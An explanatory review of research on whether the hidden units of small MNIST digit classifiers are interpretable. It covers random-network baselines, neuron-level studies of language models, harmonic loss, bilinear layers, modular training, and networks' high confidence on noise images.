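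The factor cᵢ − 0.5 is +0.5 where the clue image is fully bright and −0.5 where it is black, so S is roughly half the ink on the clue image's 1 minus half the ink elsewhere. A thin 1 in the same place scores high, while a wide, heavy 0 scores very low because it has a lot of ink around the clue's 1 and little on it. The image furthest out on the second arm was a 0.

The rule gives the same answer as the network for 96.2 percent of images, but we can infer little about the hidden layer from this agreement. Casper confirmed that the solvers had found his labeling rule, so the agreement is essentially the network's accuracy. Any network that had learned the task equally well would match the rule about as closely, whatever its hidden units did.

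The evidence about the network's internal structure comes from changing its activations. The solvers sorted the 200 units into 48 that detect a 1, 31 that detect its negative ("anti-1") and 121 that are inactive. They first tried switching off detectors by setting them to zero, but this made the network assign almost every image to class 1. The anti-1 detectors are below zero when they detect nothing, so zero counted as a detection. The solvers then set each unit to its lowest activation over all the images, which worked. With the anti-1 detectors off, the network did no better than chance on images that resemble the negative of a 1, while its answers for images that resemble a 1 hardly changed. Switching off the 48 "1" detectors had the reverse effect.

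They then used a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces many activations at once with activations from other images. The replacements are ones that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right:

- An inactive unit gets its activation from any random image.
- A detector that should be off gets its activation from another image for which it should be off.
- A detector that should be on gets its activation from another image with nearly the same score S.

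After all these replacements, 93 to 94 percent of the network's labels stayed the same when the replacement scores were within about 1 percent of the originals. Swapping whole images at random would preserve only about half the labels, because the classes are nearly equal in size. The explanation therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what this layer does.

This network has structure in every relevant sense. Many of its units can be described briefly, two directions summarise most of the layer, and a tested explanation covers most of the computation. The units match a whole digit or its negative, so someone looking only for edges and loops would miss this structure.

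It was an unusually favourable case. Casper chose a simple rule with two classes and gave a strong clue, and the 79 active units performed only two functions. Sanderson's 16 units per layer have to separate ten digits, and nobody wrote down a rule that defines a 4. The example shows that a network of this accuracy can be interpretable without having the expected parts, but not how often that happens.

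### Structure that training did not create

Random networks also have units and directions that can be described convincingly, so a convincing description isn't enough to show learned structure. A hidden unit with random weights activates most strongly for digits with ink where its weights happen to be positive. Those digits will often look alike, and a person could probably name what they share.

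*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations using a few directions at a time from a long list. Researchers use it to look for interpretable directions when single units seem to respond to a mix of things. Heap and colleagues trained these autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. For a sample of the directions, another language model described the text that activated each one, then used the description to judge which words would activate it.

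In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained original, but in the smaller models the random copies scored lower. The score does measure something, because it fell to near chance in a control where the same word entered the network as different random numbers each time. Heap and colleagues suspect that random layers preserve, or perhaps even amplify, structure already in the text.

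The trained models did differ from the random copies in a way the score didn't capture. In the trained models, directions in later layers became less tied to single words, as one would expect if the models were building more abstract concepts. In the random copies, most directions continued to respond to one or a few words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a wider pattern of such false positives. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the model correlate with whether the review is positive or negative, and a linear readout predicts this better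 than chance.

A standard correction for testing many directions removes the weak correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to deal with. The paper therefore recommends routinely comparing the trained network with one of the same design that has random weights. This comparison matters a great deal on MNIST because a linear readout of random layers can already identify most digits. A probe that reads digits from Sanderson's hidden layers would provide little evidence about training unless it clearly outperformed the same probe on the untrained network.

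Even in a trained network, many different explanations may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny feedforward network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that could compute XOR with the rest removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they also counted the ways to assign every unit a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. There were about 536 ways per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

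Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because more of the network was needed for each.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem on MNIST, with a network that only had to tell 0 from 1. Its layers had 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 hidden units. They searched only the small final part, from the first layer of three units to the output, and found 3,209 circuits that could each do that part's job alone. This doesn't show that the network relies on each of them. A network for all ten digits may allow fewer, since extra tasks reduced the count for logical functions, but there is no reason to expect just one.

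There could also be an alternative to the EIS VII solution. The score S depends strongly on how much ink an image contains, so some of the hidden units may mainly measure ink. For most digits, this would be hard to distinguish from matching a 1 or its negative. A very bold 1 would separate the two explanations because it has a lot of ink in the right place. Testing only on ordinary images would leave out cases like this, where the explanations predict different results.

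### The 2026 case for single neurons

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers gave up too early on neurons, the single units of large language models. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence that neurons are mixed.

He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in a language model with 32 billion parameters have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. He argues that many of the apparent mixtures are generalisations that grew step by step. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

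Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. After he made ordinary improvements to its design, without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A well-known neuron in the original network responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

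If that is right, a unit can look random or contradictory because the observer has guessed the wrong description. But an observer who keeps adjusting the description can find a common theme in almost any set of images, so the V-shape explanation needs testing on V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. The same summary quotes two sceptics, Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

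Later work has put the idea to tests that a random network couldn't easily pass. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one language model to zero, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. A random network has no useful predictions to preserve. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Another model used the descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text, and it was right 95 percent of the time.

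In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These have little to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

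In a companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Raising or lowering the neurons' activations changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This is good evidence that many neurons in language models have usable descriptions, though the exact share is uncertain.

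### How much of this applies to 32 units

We can't assume the percentages from language models apply to Sanderson's network. A language model has so many neurons that each can specialise in something rare, such as one name. If every unit in a layer of 16 responded only to something rare, the layer couldn't separate ten common digits.

Measurements across model sizes support this. inneratom-ai tested how many neurons 23 language models need for each word if prediction error may rise by 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 percent, so smaller models depend on a greater share of their neurons at once. In a layer of 16 units, 37.9 percent would be only six, and a network that small probably needs more. When most units contribute to every answer, each one is harder to describe separately.

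Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1, an image network, that differed in size by a factor of 300, and found that neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind. If this trend continued down to 16 units, each unit in Sanderson's first layer might respond to a broad family of patterns, such as ink anywhere in the upper left, and its weight image would show a blob. This is speculative, since even a small version of InceptionV1 is likely to be much larger than Sanderson's network, and its convolutional design favours local patterns. Still, a unit whose weights look like a blob could be responding to something we can describe.

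Shone and Dunlap's approach transfers more directly, at least to the second hidden layer. Each unit there has ten outgoing weights, one for each digit, which show how it contributes to the answer. For example, a unit with large positive weights to 4 and 9 and a large negative weight to 0 counts as evidence for a 4 or a 9 and against a 0. Sixteen such units have 160 outgoing weights, which fit in one small table. The second layer has no weight images, but this table would show which digits each unit counts for and against. The next step would be to check which test images activate each unit.

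Switching units off would need the same care as in EIS VII. A sigmoid unit has an activation of 0.5 when its weighted sum is zero, so setting its activation to 0 may change the network's answer even for images unrelated to the unit's function. A better test would be to replace the unit's activation with its activation on another image, chosen to match a proposed description. Running the same procedure on the untrained network would show how good a description has to be before it is evidence of learning.

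## Are more accurate networks easier to interpret?

More accurate networks are not generally easier to interpret. Among networks that classify photographs, the more accurate ones tend to have hidden units that people find somewhat harder to understand, although some measures show the opposite. On MNIST, changing a network's training or design can make its weights look much more like digits or strokes while barely changing its accuracy. Such weights aren't always easier to understand, because a unit whose weights look like one digit can respond most strongly to another.

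### Testing whether people understand a unit

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks that classify ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The smallest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters, and the largest has 89 million.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate a hidden unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activates the unit more. If the strong images all showed stripes, for example, a photograph of a zebra would be the better choice. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing gives 50 percent. The task fits the definition of an interpretable unit well, because it asks people to predict the unit's activation on new images.

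More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks. When the example images were real photographs, all nine networks scored around 80 percent, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but the scores showed no matching trend. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. When the examples were synthetic images optimized to activate the unit, scores were lower and seemed to fall as accuracy rose.

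A score of 80 percent also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, such as those at the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell close to chance. People could recognise what a unit responds to most but could predict little about its activation beyond that.

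### An automated score for 835 networks

Nine networks are too few to detect a moderate trend. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaced the participants with a program that compares images using DreamSim, a similarity measure fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

Let s₊(q) be the average similarity of a new photograph q to the strongly activating examples, and s₋(q) its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The difference D(q) = s₊(q) − s₋(q) measures how much more q looks like the first group. If a is the photograph that really activates the unit more and b is the other, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

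p = σ(α[D(a) − D(b)]),

where σ is the sigmoid function and α controls how quickly a difference in similarity turns into confidence. If the expression inside σ is 0, the program is guessing and p is 0.5, while a value of 2 gives 0.88. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. The only number fitted to the human data was α, using 5 percent of the units that people had judged.

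The program's scores agree well with people's. The correlation was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for single units, where random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to choose the easiest and hardest units to interpret in two networks, and 236 new participants found the first group much easier.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. The paper's graph gives a correlation of −0.54, or −0.59 if networks are compared by rank, while its text gives −0.50 and −0.55. At −0.54, accuracy accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in average scores, which leaves many accurate networks easier to interpret than less accurate ones. The averages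 varied mostly because some networks had more nearly uninterpretable units than others. The best units scored about the same in every network.

The more accurate networks are often newer designs with different kinds of layers, and any of these differences could lower the scores, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself makes units harder to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues partly addressed this problem by following one network of fixed design through 100 passes over the training images. Its average score was already well above chance before training, jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, and then declined slowly while accuracy kept rising.

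They tentatively suggest that a network first learns simple features, such as a colour that makes some categories more likely, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. Examples of units whose scores fell sharply fit this account. If it is right, the extra accuracy comes partly from features that people find hard to name.

### Measures that disagree

The number of different concepts that a layer's units detect, the measure used in the rotation experiment, gives a more favourable picture. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared this number across network designs, using each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and the researchers suggest that deeper designs allow more interpretable units. They also trained a linear classifier on each network's last convolutional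 layer to recognise human actions in photographs, a task the networks had not been trained for. Networks with more object detectors tended to do better. In a longer paper, Zhou and colleagues concluded that interpretability is relevant to how useful a representation is for other tasks.

A layer can have more detectors than another but a lower average score. Suppose one layer has 150 clear units out of 200 and another has 600 out of 2,000. The first has a better average, but the second can detect more concepts. Bau and colleagues found that width affects how many concepts a network detects. They widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it. The new network detected many more concepts, although its accuracy was half a percentage point lower.

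The two methods also measure different layers. GoogLeNet is the original InceptionV1, and according to Cammarata, its last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Network Dissection's result is based only on that layer, while the automated score covers many layers. This may help explain why GoogLeNet ranks third of four in Network Dissection but first of 835 by the automated score.

Network Dissection's best evidence on accuracy comes from versions of AlexNet that differ only in how they were trained. The standard version labels about 50.0 percent of scenes correctly. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training, raised accuracy to 50.5 percent but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered accuracy to 49.2 percent and produced more texture detectors but fewer object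 detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes a layer easier to rotate during training, which can destroy interpretable units without changing what the network can compute.

Later comparisons have not settled the matter. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually score lower on its measures of interpretability, which contradicts the negative correlation. It also reports low scores for vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches.

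Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, probably because they could rule out the photograph that looked like the weakly activating examples. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 had scored 80 percent. Subtracting the new baselines reverses their order, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23.

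Subtracting the baselines may be too strict, because knowing what a unit ignores is part of understanding it. But the result shows that a difference of a few points on this task isn't enough to rank networks. The automated score is modeled on the same task, so it may have the same problem.

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks in which ruling out an alternative doesn't help. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The features were directions found with sparse autoencoders, rather than single units. They compared six vision transformers, two trained on labelled images in the ordinary way and four general-purpose models. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80, while a model of matching size trained on labelled images scored 86.

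The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48, which was not significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that performance and interpretability are unrelated, but the data don't support such a firm conclusion. With only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.8 in either direction to be significant, so a true correlation of −0.54 would usually go undetected. The correlations for their other two measures were −0.60 and −0.48. These estimates are compatible with no relationship, but they are also close to the automated score's correlation across 835 networks.

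Their study also gives a reason to be cautious about judging features by eye. Participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose model, but it had the lowest score of the six models on the clicking task.

### From photographs to digits

These results carry over to small MNIST networks only by analogy. A convolutional unit responds to the same pattern anywhere in a photograph, so people can ask where it is active, while a hidden unit in Sanderson's network has one activation for the whole image. Most trained MNIST networks with hidden units are also within a few percentage points of one another in accuracy, while the ImageNet networks in these studies differ by 25 points or more.

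The two-photograph task might also be too easy on MNIST. If a unit's strongest images are mostly 3s and its weakest mostly 0s, a participant can match the new images by reading the digits, without learning which strokes the unit responds to. Choosing both new images from the same digit would avoid this. Even then, with only 16 units in a layer, a few unusual units could change a network's average score considerably.

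Experiments on MNIST itself allow a more direct comparison. Several change how the network trains or how its units compute while keeping accuracy nearly constant.

### Harmonic loss: the same accuracy with digit-like weights

In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two MNIST networks that have no hidden units and differ only in how they turn weights into probabilities. One reached 92.50 percent test accuracy and the other 92.49.

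The first network applied softmax and cross-entropy to the weighted sums wᵢ·x, where wᵢ is the template for digit i and x is the image. The second used harmonic loss, which measures the distance between the image and each template instead:

dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖, pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ).

The exponent n controls how much of the probability goes to the digit with the nearest template. Suppose the only digits are 3 and 8, and an image is at distance 1 from the template for 3 and distance 2 from the template for 8. With n = 2, the terms for 3 and 8 are 1 and 1/4, so the probability of a 3 is 0.8. The loss is then calculated from the probabilities as in cross-entropy.

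Harmonic loss for an image reaches zero when the template for the correct digit equals the image. No single template can equal every handwritten 3, so training produces a compromise that looks like a typical 3. With cross-entropy, the network can often keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger, and nothing makes the templates resemble the images.

The edges of the templates differ for a similar reason. In the harmonic network, unlike an ordinary one, a weight on an always-black pixel affects the output. It adds the same amount to the squared distance from every image, which makes near and far images harder to tell apart, so training tends to push the weight toward zero. After training, most weights near the border were almost exactly zero.

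The difference between the two networks is smaller than the pictures suggest. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖wᵢ − x‖² = ‖x‖² − 2wᵢ·x + ‖wᵢ‖².

The first term is the same for all ten digits, so the nearest template is the one with the largest wᵢ·x − ‖wᵢ‖²/2. This is an ordinary linear classifier with a bias of −‖wᵢ‖²/2 for each digit. Such a classifier with the harmonic weights copied into it would give the same answer for every image.

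How a linear classifier's templates look is also partly arbitrary. Adding the same picture to all ten templates changes their appearance but shifts the ten sums equally, so the classifier's answers stay the same. Ordinary training can also produce digit-like templates, as the blurry digits in the ml4a tutorial show. The harmonic templates are easier to read, but two networks with very different-looking templates can give identical answers.

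Baek and colleagues also tested networks with hidden layers, though not on MNIST. One task was to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 31. The network learns to represent each whole number as a list of 16 numbers. With harmonic loss, these lists formed a circle in almost every run, which suits a task where counting wraps around. The ordinary feedforward network often failed to form one. These results are better evidence about internal representations, but the harmonic networks also needed less training data to generalise, so the comparison doesn't hold accuracy fixed.

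### Bilinear layers: templates that describe strokes

Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, instead of applying a sigmoid or ReLU to one sum. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) use this to rewrite a whole network exactly.

The output for a digit is a weighted sum of the units' products, so it can only contain products of two inputs. All the weights for that digit fit in one symmetric table Q, where Qᵢⱼ says how much inputs i and j count together. A standard operation, eigendecomposition, then turns the output into a sum of squared template matches:

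xᵀQx = λ₁(t₁·x)² + λ₂(t₂·x)² + …

Each tₖ is a template at right angles to the others, and λₖ says how much it counts for or against the digit. For example, a unit that multiplies the brightness of two pixels has the output

x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)/√2]² − ½[(x₁ − x₂)/√2]².

The first template measures the pixels' combined brightness, and the second subtracts the difference between them. If both pixels have brightness 1, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If one has brightness 1 and the other 0, the result is ¼ − ¼ = 0.

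The MNIST networks first pass the pixels through a linear layer, but the templates can still be drawn as 28 by 28 pictures. Only a small fraction of the 512 templates for each digit have much weight. For the digit 5, the two most important positive templates respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions. The next two respond to its bottom part. Some negative templates respond to features that would rule out a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. These stroke templates are close to what Sanderson hoped to find, but they are directions rather than single hidden units.

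In an earlier paper, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, compared ways of training such a network:

| Training | Accuracy on held-out images | Appearance of the main templates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.05% | Noisy, with large weights near the border |
| Random noise added to each layer's inputs | 98.34% | Less noisy, with the border weights gone |
| The same noise, plus weight decay | About the same as standard | Cleanest |

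The first and last networks are about equally accurate, but their templates look quite different. Keeping only ten templates per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the clear templates account for most of the accuracy. In the later paper, the most important templates from different random starts had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Dropout had no visible effect on the templates, even at high rates.

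Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on Casper's secret rule, which sorts digits by their similarity to one image of a 1. A single template dominated, and it showed the target image. They could read the rule from the weights without the data or Casper's clue, both of which the solvers of the original challenge had used. But the method doesn't work on Casper's convolutional network, so the rule was easier to find because they chose a different design.

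### Modular training: putting related units together

Another way to make a network easier to interpret is to divide it into modules, groups of units that connect mostly to one another. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduces brain-inspired modular training, which gives every hidden unit a position in space and penalizes long connections. A follow-up, *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), describes the method as a combination of three components.

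The first ingredient is a penalty on the size of every weight, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The second makes the penalty grow with the length of the connection. If the penalty is size times length, a weight of 0.5 across four steps is penalized as much as a weight of 2 across one step. Gradient descent can then keep a long connection only if it lowers the classification error by more than the penalty it adds. The last ingredient swaps the positions of units during training when this shortens their connections.

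Swapping units only reorders them, which makes the network's existing arrangement easier to see without changing its answers. The penalties change the network itself by favouring solutions with few, short connections, and too strong a penalty would eventually remove connections the network needs. A fair test on MNIST would therefore report accuracy at several penalty strengths and compare the result with an ordinary network whose units had been rearranged in the same way.

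Such a test would also need a measure of modularity. The usual one in network science is the share of connection strength within modules minus the share expected if the same units were connected at random. With two equally connected modules, the expected share is half, so if 90 percent of the strength lies within modules, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

A high value means that a network divides into parts, but not that a person can describe what each part does. Rescaling ReLU units can also change the value without affecting any output. For digits, the most useful parts might even lower the value. A unit that detects an upper loop would help to recognise both 8 and 9, so it would have strong connections to both outputs.

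Pruning and dropout are simpler ways to change a network's structure, and neither necessarily produces modules. For example, Koster and colleagues' masks removed connections to the empty background, but that alone doesn't divide a network into parts with separate functions.

The evidence on dropout is mixed. AlexNet had more object detectors when trained with dropout, but bilinear MNIST networks showed no visible difference. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that dropout made concepts clearer but also more redundant, with more units representing the same thing. This is plausible because a network that loses random units during training benefits from spares. Redundancy works against separate modules because the same job is done in several places.

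### Are digit-like weights a better representation?

A method reveals structure if it describes a network that already exists, and imposes it if it changes which network training produces. The bilinear decomposition reveals structure, because it is done after training and reproduces the network's output exactly. If Q is written directly in terms of pixels, the network's outputs over all possible images determine it completely, so reordering or rescaling hidden units doesn't change it. However, the first linear layer allows some freedom in how Pearce and colleagues split Q into templates. Harmonic loss, the penalties in modular training, and the noise that cleans up bilinear templates all impose structure.

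Training with noise imposes structure on a network's templates, but the cleaner templates still reflect a real improvement in what the network does. In bilinear networks trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues lowered accuracy by adding a pattern only to pixels near the border that contain ink in fewer than 1 percent of images. They designed the pattern from the weights alone, and it reduced accuracy more than random patterns did. The messy border weights were therefore a weakness that ordinary test images rarely expose.

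A template's appearance can be misleading. In one bilinear network, the most important positive template for the digit 1 had its three highest activations on images of 4s. A negative template that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels the response to 4s, so the network can still answer correctly. Someone who saw only the positive template and called it a detector for 1s would predict its activation badly.

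Patterns that don't look like digits can also activate a digit-like template. To make a bilinear network mistake other digits for a 3, Pearce and colleagues built a pattern that matches one template for 3 but has no overlap with the other main templates. For example, if two-pixel templates are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the pattern (1, −1.33) has a match of 1 with the first and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 with the second, but looks like neither. Similarly, the pattern that exploited the template for 3 did not resemble a 3, although the template did.

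Whole-digit templates also differ from the reusable parts Sanderson had in mind, since a template for 9 doesn't represent a loop that an 8 could share. Such templates may suit MNIST simply because every digit has the same size and position. When Pearce and colleagues shifted the training digits by up to about seven pixels, the network learned separate templates for similar patterns at several locations. When they trained on small pictures of clothing instead, the main templates acted as edge detectors for features such as the gap between trouser legs. The same kind of network can therefore learn edges, strokes or whole digits, depending on which helps separate the classes.

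## What can accuracy miss about what the network has learned?

Test accuracy averages over images that resemble the training images, so it can't distinguish rules that agree on those images and differ elsewhere. Tests with noise, altered digits and misleading colours can distinguish some of these rules, but we learn much less from such tests about how the hidden units carry out a rule.

If a network gives two images different outputs, every hidden layer must give them different activations, because the network computes its outputs from those layers. But inputs with different hidden activations can still produce the same output, as (3, 1) and (1, 3) did in the sum-and-difference network.

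### Confident answers to noise

Sanderson's 3Blue1Brown network confidently labeled an image of random noise as a 5. He takes this as a sign that the network "has no idea how to draw" digits, and as further evidence that it missed the more general patterns.

Many other MNIST classifiers do the same. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made 10,000 images by drawing every pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

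| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax outputs | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate sigmoid outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier, softmax outputs | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | 0% | – |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A radial basis function network responds only to images close to stored points, so its outputs are low for unfamiliar images. The first two rows show that some of the confidence comes from the output layer. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, while separate sigmoids, which Sanderson also used, can all stay low.

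The softmax maxout network answered 5 in 45.3 percent of its errors and 8 in none of them. Sanderson's network also answered 5, though this may be a coincidence.

A network's outputs can distinguish digits from noise even when its confidence on noise is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a feedforward network with three layers of 256 units and 1.69 percent test error. Its average confidence was 83 percent on uniform noise, where every brightness from 0 to 1 is equally likely, but a randomly chosen digit got higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 99 percent of the time. On normally distributed noise, its average confidence was 91 percent, and the digit got higher confidence about 90 percent of the time.

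### What noise does to sigmoid units

Uniform noise has an average brightness of 0.5, compared with about 0.13 for MNIST digits. For a unit with weights wᵢ and bias b, the weighted sum over such noise has

average = 0.5 × Σwᵢ + b, standard deviation = √(Σwᵢ² / 12).

Suppose a hypothetical unit has no bias and 784 weights that average −0.05, with a root-mean-square size of 0.2. Its weighted sum for noise is about −19.6 and varies by only about 1.6 between noise images, so its activation is practically 0 every time. A digit with its ink spread evenly over the same weights would give a sum of about −5. Real digits vary widely around that value because their ink falls in particular places.

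If most of the first layer's units are this unbalanced, almost every image of uniform noise produces the same pattern of zeros and ones, so the second layer receives the same 16 numbers and the network gives the same answer. Those numbers don't identify the image as noise, because a sigmoid's activation lies between 0 and 1 for any image. If digits also push many units close to 0 or 1, the later layers have learned to give confident answers to similar patterns.

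As an image gets brighter and brighter, each first-layer unit in a sigmoid network settles at 0 or 1, so the network's outputs settle at fixed values. Those values may be high for one digit or low for all ten, depending on the weights.

Brightness is only part of the explanation. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports that a network with two layers of 64 units still gave a confidence above 0.5 to most digits whose pixels had been shuffled, which leaves their brightness unchanged. Shuffling moves about half the ink into the 384 border pixels, where the weights are mostly left over from random initialization. The network's answer to a shuffled digit may therefore depend heavily on weights that training barely changed.

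### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes a ReLU network's confidence in one class as close to 100 percent as you like. This can happen because the output of a ReLU unit has no upper limit.

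As long as the same ReLU units stay above zero, the output sums are a linear function of the image plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a.

The space of inputs divides into finitely many regions of this kind, each with its own V and a. Every region is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. If we scale an image x by an ever larger factor α, it must eventually enter a last region and stay there. In that region, digit k leads digit l by

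f_k(αx) − f_l(αx) = α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l),

where v_k is the row of V for digit k. For the digit with the largest v_k·x, every lead grows without limit, and its softmax probability

1 / (1 + Σ e^−[f_k(αx) − f_l(αx)]), summed over the other digits l,

approaches 1. Suppose the lead over each of the nine other digits is 2α − 1. The confidence is 23 percent at α = 1, 94 percent at α = 3 and 99.9 percent at α = 5. The proof needs only that no region has identical rows of V for two digits, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

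The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness can't exceed 1, but in practice this limit did little to prevent high confidence. For a convolutional MNIST network, Hein and colleagues typically had to scale uniform noise by only 1.5 to reach 99.9 percent confidence. When they cut the scaled pixels back to the allowed range, confidence was still above 95 percent for 98.7 percent of the images. But the same network's confidence averaged only 46 percent on blurred noise, so a single noise image is a poor guide to how a network treats noise in general.

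### Does confidence on noise mean poor features?

Networks with good features often give confident answers to noise, which weakens Sanderson's inference. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested a convolutional MNIST network with 0.94 percent error. They started with random pixels and repeatedly altered them, keeping the changes that raised the network's confidence in a digit. Within 50 rounds, they had images for every digit that looked like static to a person but that the network classified with at least 99.99 percent confidence. They also easily fooled AlexNet, whose first-layer filters are a textbook example of edge detectors.

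Unlike Sanderson's images, these came from a search, which can find rare weaknesses that random noise would miss. They still show that a network with local filters, including edge detectors, can assign very high confidence to its classification of a meaningless picture.

When Nguyen and colleagues generated images with a method that favours regular patterns, the images for "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and those for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half. They conclude that networks learn features that distinguish one class from the others more than they learn an object's overall structure. This fits the training task, because a network can tell a 2 from the other digits using some evidence that only 2s provide, without knowing everything that makes a drawing a 2.

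Researchers can also change the response to noise while barely changing anything else. In *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, each unit's activation gets an extra factor,

exp(−‖x − c‖² / s²),

which falls towards zero as the input x moves away from a centre c. With a large width s, the converted network kept all its old weights and gave the same outputs for digits, but it was less confident on noise. After one more pass through the training images with a penalty on the width, almost all noise images got equal outputs for the ten digits. Accuracy stayed above 97 percent on held-out digits. The first of these changes left the weight images exactly as they were, so the response to noise can't be a measure of how good they are.

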